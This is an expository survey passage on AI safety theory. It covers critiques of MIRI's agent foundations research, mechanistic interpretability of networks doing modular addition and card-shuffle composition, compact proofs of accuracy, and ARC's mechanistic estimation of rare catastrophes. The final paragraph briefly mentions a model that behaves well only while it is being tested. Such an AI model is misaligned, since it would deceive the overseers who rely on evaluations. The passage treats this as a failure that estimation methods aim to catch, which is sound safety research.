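In 2017, Daniel Dewey explained why he doubted that MIRI's research programme would help. He led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded MIRI. He agreed that developers need some description of an advanced system that justifies confidence in it, and that AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor are unsatisfying as descriptions. But he put the chance that MIRI's theories would apply to advanced systems at about 25%.

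One reason was that Dewey knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. He said that attempts to do this were most likely to change his mind. Researchers have since made some. For example, Feder and Urbanke correctly calculated from Bayesian theory how badly transformers would do on scrambled symbols. This weakens Dewey's objection to ideal theories in general. It supports MIRI's programme less, because the data were artificial and the theory was ordinary Bayesian prediction, which is much older than MIRI.

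Dewey also understood from other researchers that relating leading AI systems to axiomatic descriptions would be extremely difficult, and that past attempts had taught researchers less than other kinds of theory and experiment. This is still largely true of language models, because nobody can compute the exact Bayesian answer for ordinary text.

Another worry was that practical systems, which can only approximate an ideal, might need too much computation to do so or might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive. Dewey had no evidence about this. Li and Teng's 2026 theorem provides some for prediction. It shows that a predictor with nearly the lowest possible average loss can still do very badly on rare sources.

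Finally, MIRI's concepts might be the wrong ones. Dewey thought someone might correctly describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor and still not understand how it works or how it might fail. Transformers, for example, fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on, probably because of the way they encode position, which has no counterpart in the ideal theory.

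Dewey lowered his estimate further because few AI researchers supported the programme. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and most of them were unenthusiastic. He estimated a chance of about 20% that the mature theory would significantly help people build safe systems if they did little other safety research. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Taking that alternative into account, he put the chance that MIRI's theories would be very helpful at about 10%.

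Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, replied that the point about precedent was reasonable in general. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as tree search and penalties for complexity. He gave the basic theory of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better precedents. Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way.

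Soares also corrected the impression that MIRI expected any tiny flaw to cause a catastrophe. He thought that a system with a serious flaw would most likely fail to work. He worried instead about early choices that seem small, like the decision in the 1970s to mark the end of a string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice still causes security holes.

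Soares wanted something different from what Dewey had looked for. Engineers use Bayes' theorem to choose methods and identify their flaws, even though it doesn't describe the steps inside most programs. If that counts as success, a theory can succeed without describing any particular system. However, a person can apply Bayes' theorem by hand to a problem about two coins, and engineers don't yet have anything as usable from logical induction.

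### Messy systems and principled ones

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, described a related disagreement between MIRI researchers, including Soares, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano. They disagreed about whether to work on the safety of "messy" AI systems, such as those found by gradient descent, or to develop "principled" ones based on something like Bayesian probability theory. Taylor set out the intuitions behind each position and checked MIRI's side with Soares.

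MIRI's researchers thought that subjects that seem messy often turn out to have simple principles once someone works out the algorithm involved. An example is minimax, the rule classic chess programs use to choose moves. In principle, people could have discovered it by observing how they think ahead in games. If a machine approximates such a rule, its builders can explain why it makes a given move, because they would make the move for the same reason. If they instead train a network to predict mathematics, they get predictions from a black box, and the puzzle of logical uncertainty remains unsolved.

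Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be as messy as biology, which has a few large principles, such as evolution, but much that no simple rule captures. Many AI researchers had tried to formalise how people think, and their systems had often performed worse than systems that learned from data. He also thought that safety researchers, as a small part of the field, were unlikely to invent a principled method that outperformed everyone else's. They would do better to look for ways to make the most effective methods safe, even if those methods were messy.

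The second prediction has held up well so far, since today's leading systems come from training. But a messy system can still have a principled account of its task. In Marr's terms, Christiano's claim is about the algorithm, whereas the Bayesian results are about the task. Feder and Urbanke's transformers learned their weights in training, and their losses still followed from a short definition. MIRI wanted more, because builders can't use a theory of the task alone to explain why a system gave a particular answer.

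Taylor found both sets of intuitions at least somewhat compelling, and saw near agreement on one point. Both sides wanted a theory of how a safe system could learn simple rules of reasoning that work even when there is no quick way to check the answer, such as when working out what is happening in a distant galaxy. Humans have apparently learned such rules. Taylor suggested that theorists might find an algorithm too slow to run, and that engineers might then train a practical system to imitate it.

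### Momentum or fitness

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked whether rationality is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for it in terms of more basic traits, because an organism's fitness depends on its whole body, genes and surroundings. Ngo called the expectation that rationality resembles momentum "realism about rationality", and he thought MIRI's approach made most sense to people who held it.

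Ngo was sceptical because the intelligence we know, in animals, people and neural networks, is messy. We often predict people's behaviour by treating them as consistent agents with beliefs and goals. This works well in everyday life but may not work for a much more intelligent agent. Ngo wanted to know whether this picture of agents is like Newton's physics, which remains a good approximation until speeds become very high, or like a prehistoric person's intuitions about falling objects, which would be of little use in space.

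Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied that he thought rationality was closer to fitness, but that MIRI's case didn't depend much on whether it was. The theory of evolution explained many similarities between species that biologists already knew about, even though fitness is hard to pin down. Demski thought a comparable theory of reasoning was worth looking for.

In response, Ngo accepted that researchers might find a theory of what intelligence is, but he still doubted that studying the limit of perfect intelligence would lead them to it. Einstein learned a lot by imagining extreme speeds, but it is much less clear that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have infinitely many offspring. "Perfect fitness" may be meaningless, and Ngo suspected that perfect rationality is too.

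Demski answered that MIRI had inherited the idea of a perfect reasoner from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to dismantle it. He saw logical induction as a theory of bounded reasoners because it drops the assumption that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. He conceded that it still needs massive computing power, and that MIRI generally started from an ideal and tried to make it more realistic. Ngo doubted that this approach would make much progress if the ideal itself was incoherent.

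Both have a point about logical induction. It uses a computable algorithm to remove an unrealistic assumption that Bayesian theory requires, so the starting point was evidently coherent enough to build on. But its guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited time, and Ngo's objection applies to that limitation.

### How exact a theory has to be

Rohin Shah, whose objection to coherence arguments appeared earlier, was more concerned with what people could build on a theory of rationality. People make complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore the machine code that does the addition, because the result is almost always right. Engineers could not have made a search engine if they had had to think about individual logic gates. But people can stack many layers only if each is extremely reliable.

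Shah thought that a less exact theory supports conclusions about what it directly concerns, but not much beyond that. Doctors can infer from the theory of evolution, for instance, that overusing antibiotics will make bacteria resistant. MIRI's theory would have to change how people do machine learning, which would then have to change how advanced systems behave. Shah guessed that no theory of rationality would be exact enough to support these two or more steps.

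Others in the discussion thought he was asking for too much. Management theory is inexact, but firms that take management advice still seem to become more productive. People can also build further layers on a theory that sometimes fails if they know how often it does. Individual transistors fail, but computers keep working because engineers designed them to tolerate some failures. A reader commenting on Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020) similarly argued that a precise theory is valuable because people can calculate how much accuracy they lose by simplifying it.

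This is a useful standard for the theories covered so far. The Bayesian account of prediction meets it to some extent, because Li and Teng's theorem limits how large the error can be when the excess loss is small and the source has a known weight. Logical induction doesn't meet it, because nobody can compute how far its prices are from their final values. Shah expected any theory of agents that are part of their own world to have error bounds too wide to be useful.

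### Clarifying, designing and describing

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, noticed that people in this debate were often defending or attacking different claims. The most modest claim is that the research has some value for safety. Some critics dispute even this, because better theory might also help people build dangerous systems sooner. Wei Dai, who has argued that decision theory is useful for safety, gave this risk as a reason he stopped working on it.

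MIRI's supporters usually made a stronger claim, that making advanced AI safe is hopeless without this research. Rice and Manheim distinguish three ways the theory might be needed. It might make researchers less confused, help them design a safe system from scratch, or let them predict what any given system will do. A supporter needs only one of these to be right, plus the claim that research on the safety of trained systems is unlikely to succeed. A critic can reject all three or expect the research on trained systems to succeed.

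The claim about confusion doesn't require an exact theory. If it is right, people who know the theory will ask better questions and notice mistakes they would otherwise miss. Older ideal theories have clearly helped in this way. Probability theory and utility theory define consistency, which let researchers test language models for drifting predictions and circular preferences. There is much less evidence that MIRI's own theories have helped. Ngo also objected that work on machine learning or in cognitive psychology can reduce confusion too. That seems right, and it undermines the claim that MIRI's research is indispensable, but it doesn't show that the research is useless.

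Design is a more demanding goal because researchers would need a theory exact enough to build an advanced system whose reasoning they understand. But one such system would be enough, and they could ignore systems made in other ways. Demski expected people to be able to do this eventually. That may still be possible, but nobody has yet built a capable system from such a theory. As Rice and Manheim point out, Dewey's argument implies that the theory will be irrelevant if people first build advanced systems another way, and developers have made trained systems far more capable in the meantime.

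A theory that described every system would have to work even for networks whose builders don't understand them. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for such a theory, although some critics seemed to think MIRI was promising one. John Wentworth, a safety researcher outside MIRI, made it his goal. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws governing individual particles but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate from those laws in practice.

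Researchers can test whether a theory of ideal reasoning fits trained systems by deriving behaviour from the theory and comparing it with what the systems do. Small transformers come very close to the Bayesian answer on data like their training data, but may not on other data. A utility function predicts most of a large language model's choices, but the same model can prefer an outcome less after the outcome improves. Ideal theories are therefore relevant to trained systems, but the fit so far is too uneven to assume that a new system will fit.

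The theorem by Richens and colleagues is closer to what Wentworth wanted because it covers every agent that is competent enough, regardless of its internal structure. But it derives only the agent's world model, and none of the agents they tested was competent enough to meet its conditions.

### What became of the programme

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, agent foundations was its main focus from 2013. In 2017 MIRI turned to a new set of projects that involved much more engineering, while continuing to support agent foundations on a smaller scale. Soares wrote in 2020 that these newer projects had "largely failed", but his remark did not concern agent foundations.

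In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities because it had come to think that technical safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments might be persuaded to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than humans. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that it was parting ways with the Agent Foundations team, whose members would continue as independent researchers. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, and asked for donations to support his work. The programme therefore lost MIRI's backing mainly because MIRI expected to run out of time, not because anyone had shown that the theory couldn't work.

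People still disagree about the theory's value. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee, speaking personally, called the team an obvious success at the time and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Even if that is correct, it is evidence that the theory clarified people's thinking but doesn't show that it describes any trained system.

Other researchers have kept working on related questions. Meulemans and colleagues' *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses the first topic on MIRI's list, agents that are part of the world they model. In 2026, Li and Teng published their theorem about approximate predictors, and Cifuentes extended the theorem about world models.

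Unlike logical induction, the two results from 2026 apply to systems that fall short of the best possible performance by a stated amount, such as η bits of extra loss or a fraction δ of the best chance of success. When researchers can calculate the best possible performance, as they can for small artificial sources and environments, they can measure a trained system's shortfall and work out which guarantees still hold.

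## Recovering a complete algorithm from a small network

Researchers can start from the weights of a trained network, rather than from an ideal, and try to work out the steps it performs. They have made the most progress with networks that add two numbers modulo a prime, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by that prime. For example, 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7.

This task doesn't require a network, since a programmer can write it in one line of code. But researchers know every correct answer and can test the network on every input, so they can check a proposed account of its algorithm far more thoroughly than they could for a language model.

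### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network takes two numbers, a and b, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs.

The algorithm they found in its weights arranges the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. For a modulus p and a frequency k, the number n sits at the angle wn, where w is k/p of a full turn. The network starts by converting a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. Attention and the neurons then combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

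cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights contain the sine and cosine for each candidate answer c, and a third identity gives its score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

With modulus 7, a = 3, b = 5 and frequency 1, each step is 51.4 degrees. The angle for 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the angle for 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The identities give a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of 0.782 for the sum of the angles, which is the point at 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. The score for c = 1 is 0.623² + 0.782² = 1. The table shows the scores for all seven candidates.

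| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
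| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

A cosine equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because 7 is prime, that happens at each of these frequencies only when a + b − c is a multiple of 7, so c = 1 always scores highest. With frequency 1 alone, c = 0 and c = 2 score only 0.38 lower. Frequency 2 gives those two low scores and has different runners-up, c = 4 and c = 5, so adding the scores from both frequencies widens the lead to 1.60. With all three frequencies, the lead is 3.50.

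Using several frequencies matters much more at modulus 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99.

### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as a or b increased. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that the network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

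They then fitted the scores with a sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency. This sum accounted for 95% of the variance. Replacing the real scores with it cut the test loss to about a fifth of its previous value, so the 5% it left out had slightly worsened the network's predictions.

The interventions supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, whereas removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The neurons pass on the five frequencies along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

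### An algorithm that forms before the test scores show it

The network soon got all its training pairs right, but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Its accuracy on the other pairs then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to define two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the algorithm starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. A network that has memorised its training pairs barely uses the five frequencies, so excluded loss rises as the network starts to rely on the algorithm.

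For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was switching to the algorithm, but an evaluator looking only at test results would have seen no improvement. Training then removed the memorised answers, and the test loss dropped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The circular algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table, and their networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar.

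Computing either measure requires knowing the five frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. They could therefore explain the jump afterwards but could not predict when it would come.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports signs of the algorithm even in networks that failed to generalise because many of their training labels were wrong. The researchers extracted the positions of the waves from the weights and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 0.40% for the originals. But part of the algorithm came from the researchers, who supplied the clean waves themselves.

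### Clocks and pizzas

The algorithm has to multiply a cosine that depends on a by one that depends on b, and attention can do that. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without this ability by training transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that it only added the two inputs.

Both kinds placed the numbers on circles. But the networks with fixed attention seemed to work with the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle, so Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the "pizza" and the original one the "clock". The midpoint's angle is half of w(a + b), or directly opposite that, and doubling the angle gives the right direction in either case. The score becomes

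|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the example with modulus 7 and frequency 1, the extra factor for 3 and 5 is 0.62. The answer 1 still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. For 3 and 6, which are almost opposite each other on the circle, the factor is only 0.22. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about their sum.

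This formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores of a fixed-attention network reduced to one circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. It also correctly predicted that the reduced network would fail on pairs a particular distance apart. The network got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. A clock network with three circles got every pair right.

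It now looks less certain that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of the original clock networks and studied all the neurons of one frequency together. The inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc as in a pizza network. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Networks that receive a and b through separate weights instead kept a circle for each number. Together the two circles form the surface of a doughnut, and the pizza's disc is a flattened version of that surface.

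This is good evidence about what the neurons receive, but Zhong and colleagues had also found a difference in the outputs. They measured how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between a and b, and got 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values of at least 0.976 for networks trained with several learning rules. These values are consistent with clocks, but the networks receive a and b through separate weights, and a doughnut arrangement would also score high, so this measure alone can't show which arrangement they use.

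### A common description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all follow a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For instance, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

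A prime modulus can't be split like this, but a network can do something similar with overlapping groups of answers. In the table above, frequency 1 gives positive scores only to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 only to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both groups. On this account, each neuron is active for a group of answers that are neighbours at its frequency, and the network combines the groups.

McCracken and colleagues also worked out how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever the number of frequencies m satisfies

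m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough to give a lead of more than 0.6. Making the modulus ten times larger adds only about two. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and Nanda's network, with five, is close to the calculated figure.

The common description covers more networks than the clock or the pizza, but in less detail. It leaves open how a particular network carries out the steps, so it doesn't predict, for example, that a pizza network will do poorly on numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

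### Two readings of the same network

Modular addition is one of a larger family of tasks that involve combining two operations from a group. A group is a set of operations in which any two can be combined into another one in the set and every operation can be undone (there are a few further conditions). For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group, and a network can learn to predict which single shuffle has the same effect as two in a row.

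*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that such networks turn each shuffle into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for each candidate. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the circular algorithm is a special case. Even networks that differed only in their random starting weights used different sets of matrices. The account fitted one network's scores well, with two patterns explaining 84.8% of their variance.

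In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that each test one fact, such as whether the combined shuffle moves card 1 to place 5. If the first shuffle moves card 1 to place 3, the second must move the card in place 3 to place 5. The first shuffle adds a number to the neuron's input that depends on where it moves card 1, and the second adds a number that depends on which place's card it moves to place 5. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. Twenty-five facts of this kind identify the shuffle.

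If only the cancelling matters, the network should still work when the signs of both numbers are reversed, but fail when only one is. Accuracy was 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They also showed that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits their own account equally well.

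Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, think that both teams described individual neurons correctly but didn't fully explain how the neurons work together. They discovered these gaps when they tried to turn the explanations into proofs of accuracy. Their account combines the two descriptions and adds the missing structure, but they claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained on shuffles of five. They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the account based on card positions could not fit, and the results still seemed to support that account, which shows that an account can pass a reasonable set of interventions and still be wrong.

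### Why training finds waves

None of this explains why a network should use waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives them from a general principle about training. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer. Larger weights widen every gap, so a fair comparison between networks holds the total size of the weights fixed. When training penalises large weights, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible margin as that penalty shrinks towards zero.

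Morwani and colleagues apply this to a network with one hidden layer, in which a neuron adds a score of (u(a) + v(b))² × w(c) to candidate c. Here u, v and w are lists of weights, with one entry for each number. Expanding the square gives a product of u(a) and v(b), which is the only part that depends on both inputs. Averaged over all inputs and all wrong answers, the neuron's contribution to the gap is

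2/((p − 1)p²) × Σ û(j)v̂(j)ŵ(−j),

where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in u, and the sum runs over the frequencies other than zero.

A neuron with the largest average gap must be a pure wave, because each term multiplies three strengths and the total is largest when all the strength is in one frequency. Suppose the squared strengths in each list must add up to 1. With a single frequency, the product is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. With two frequencies of equal strength, each strength is 0.71 and each product is 0.35, for a total of 0.71.

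The margin depends on the smallest gap, however, so the neurons together must keep every wrong answer's score well below the right one's. Using every frequency achieves this, as the last column of the table shows, where all six wrong answers score −0.5. Morwani and colleagues prove that with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin has one frequency per neuron and uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Some weights that are not pure waves also give the right answer for every pair, but with a smaller margin. Networks that the researchers trained came close to the predicted margin and had the predicted waves.

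They prove a similar theorem for some other groups, including the shuffles of five cards. This theorem predicts the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues saw in the weights, but those patterns aren't enough to determine how the network combines two shuffles.

For modulus 113 the theorem predicts 56 frequencies, but Nanda's transformer used five. The theorem assumes that neurons square their input, that the size of the weights is measured in an unusual way, that the network trains on every pair, and that training finds the best possible weights. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use only a handful of frequencies, instead of all of them, when they have a second layer or learn their own encoding of the numbers, but they don't know why. The theorem doesn't explain grokking either, because it assumes training on every pair. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026)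 follows two-layer networks through training and describes weight decay as gradually removing the unwanted frequencies.

### How the account does on the four tests

Anyone who knows that the network adds modulo 113 can predict its answers, so the circular algorithm needs to predict more than those. It also predicts most of the variation in the scores the network gives all 113 candidate answers for every pair of inputs. Nanda and colleagues found much the same structure in networks with other primes and more layers. The pizza formula predicts which sums a cut-down network will get wrong, much as a chess program's search rule predicts its blunders.

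The account of Nanda's network also passes the test of intervention, although the work on shuffles is a reason for caution. It does very well on compression, since five frequencies and their strengths replace more than 200,000 weights while losing only 5% of the variance in the scores. It passes the test of derivation only in part. The margin principle explains why a simplified network uses waves, with one frequency per neuron, but nobody has derived why the transformer learned five frequencies, or why it learned those particular five.

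The task made this possible. It has an exact mathematical structure, and Fourier analysis, the natural tool for studying it, is two centuries old. The network did nothing else, so the researchers didn't have to separate addition from other abilities that used the same neurons. They could also check their account against the network on all 12,769 pairs. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work, and Stander and colleagues found their project hard despite similar advantages.

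The inputs don't have to be tidy symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add from pictures of numbers. But the task was still modular addition, so the researchers knew which periodic features to look for.

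## Checking an explanation by proof or by estimate

An explanation can fit a network's outputs, pass a reasonable set of interventions and still be wrong, as happened with the networks trained on card shuffles. Proof is a stricter check. If researchers can use an explanation to prove how often a network is right, without running it on every input, the explanation must capture something about how the network works. The length of the proof then roughly measures how much they have understood.

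### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. This proves a network's accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of how the network works.

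Each network's single attention head weights the numbers by size, almost regardless of their order, and copies them to the output in proportion to their weights. The weight grows about 3.4 times with each increase of 1 in the number. If the input is 10, 12, 11, 5, then 12 gets about 73% of the attention, 11 gets 21%, 10 gets 6% and 5 gets almost none.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is a run of that program on one network's weights, which gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy. The run makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured proof length in arithmetic operations. They wrote 102 such programs.

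One of the programs relies on the way attention averages the numbers it copies. Given the input 7, 3, 20, 5, it keeps the largest number and the last one, and fills the other places with copies of a single number, as in 7, 7, 20, 5 and 3, 3, 20, 5. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on all these simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. The program then has to check on the order of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. The guaranteed accuracy is a little lower than the true accuracy, because the program counts the original as wrong if the network gets any of the simpler inputs wrong.

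Shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they use the finding that attention depends on the size of the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number in the input. The program can therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case in that group. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, the program assumes that part does as much harm as possible.

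| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding minimums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A simplified path from the last number to the output, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

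The third and fourth proofs differ by one trick. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on a quantity y. When y is 0, the first part is 0 and the second lies between 9 and 11. When y is 1, the first part is 10 and the second lies between −1 and 1. The total is therefore never below 9. A program that finds the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1, because it uses a different y for each. If it first moves the second part's average for each y (10 when y is 0, 0 when y is 1) into the first part, the first part is always 10, the remainder is never below −1, and the program gets 9. Gross and colleagues could tell where this would help because they knew which parts of the network barely varied.

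Some of the short proofs replace the whole table of attention scores with a single pattern, the size of the number. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantee was higher for networks whose real table was closer to that pattern, although this explained at most 41% of the variation. A loose guarantee can therefore be a sign that the explanation leaves something out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used them this way on the card-shuffling networks.

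Gross and colleagues admit that their proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the networks. They also had to calculate the copying step in full because they never found a method that required less computation.

### Small errors and worst cases

The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would make the proof shorter still, and each simplification introduces only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues tried this, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless.

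A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign. If their signs are random, the total is usually around 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it contains a reason why the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. This is a serious obstacle for larger networks, because errors can build up through many more layers.

Their transformers also had no blocks of neurons, which are much harder to summarise. Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross (2024) worked on this problem in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, using networks that follow the "pizza" method of adding on a circle. Such a network starts from the midpoint between two numbers, at an angle ψ, and has to double that angle. Their explanation is that the neurons carry out numerical integration. Apart from a common factor, a neuron with its own fixed angle φ outputs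 max(0, cos(ψ − φ)), and the output weights multiply this by cos(2φ). Adding up over all possible values of φ gives

∫ max(0, cos(ψ − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2ψ),

which contains the doubled angle. A real network has finitely many neurons, and each one supplies the area of one thin rectangle under this curve. When ψ is 0, the exact answer is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons give 0.785 and sixteen give 0.693.

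Mathematicians already knew how to bound the error of such sums, so Yip and colleagues could bound the error of the whole layer without checking every pair of inputs. Here the proof did lead to new understanding, since earlier work had treated this layer largely as a black box. The proof also depended on a piece of calculus that happened to fit the task.

### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, works on such estimates. Its starting point is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out in 2022. Under this presumption, an estimator treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a reason they are related, and then revises the estimate.

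An estimate that assumes inputs are independent can be badly wrong, but each new reason to revise it can improve it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a hidden unit computes h = max(0, x₁ + x₂). If the inputs are independent, their sum has variance 2. The average of max(0, z) for a normal z with mean 0 is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the estimate for the average of h is 1.414 × 0.399 = 0.56. If we then notice that both inputs include the same earlier activation, which gives them a covariance of 0.5, the variance of the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 and the estimate rises to 0.69. If the covariance were −1 instead, the inputs would always cancel and the correct average would be 0.

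The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use such estimates for catastrophes that are too rare to find by testing. In an example from its *Competing with sampling*, a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ trials, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. However, if the conditions always occurred together, the real probability would be one in a million, and an estimate that missed the reason for this would be a trillion times too low.

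ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network, and acknowledges that it has no formal definition of the term. The main rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes n bits, the known structure suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred trial inputs all give an output of 1. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it counts only the hundred observed outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs until there is some reason to change it. This caution is deliberate, since sampling would overrate a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, and a mechanistic estimator would not.

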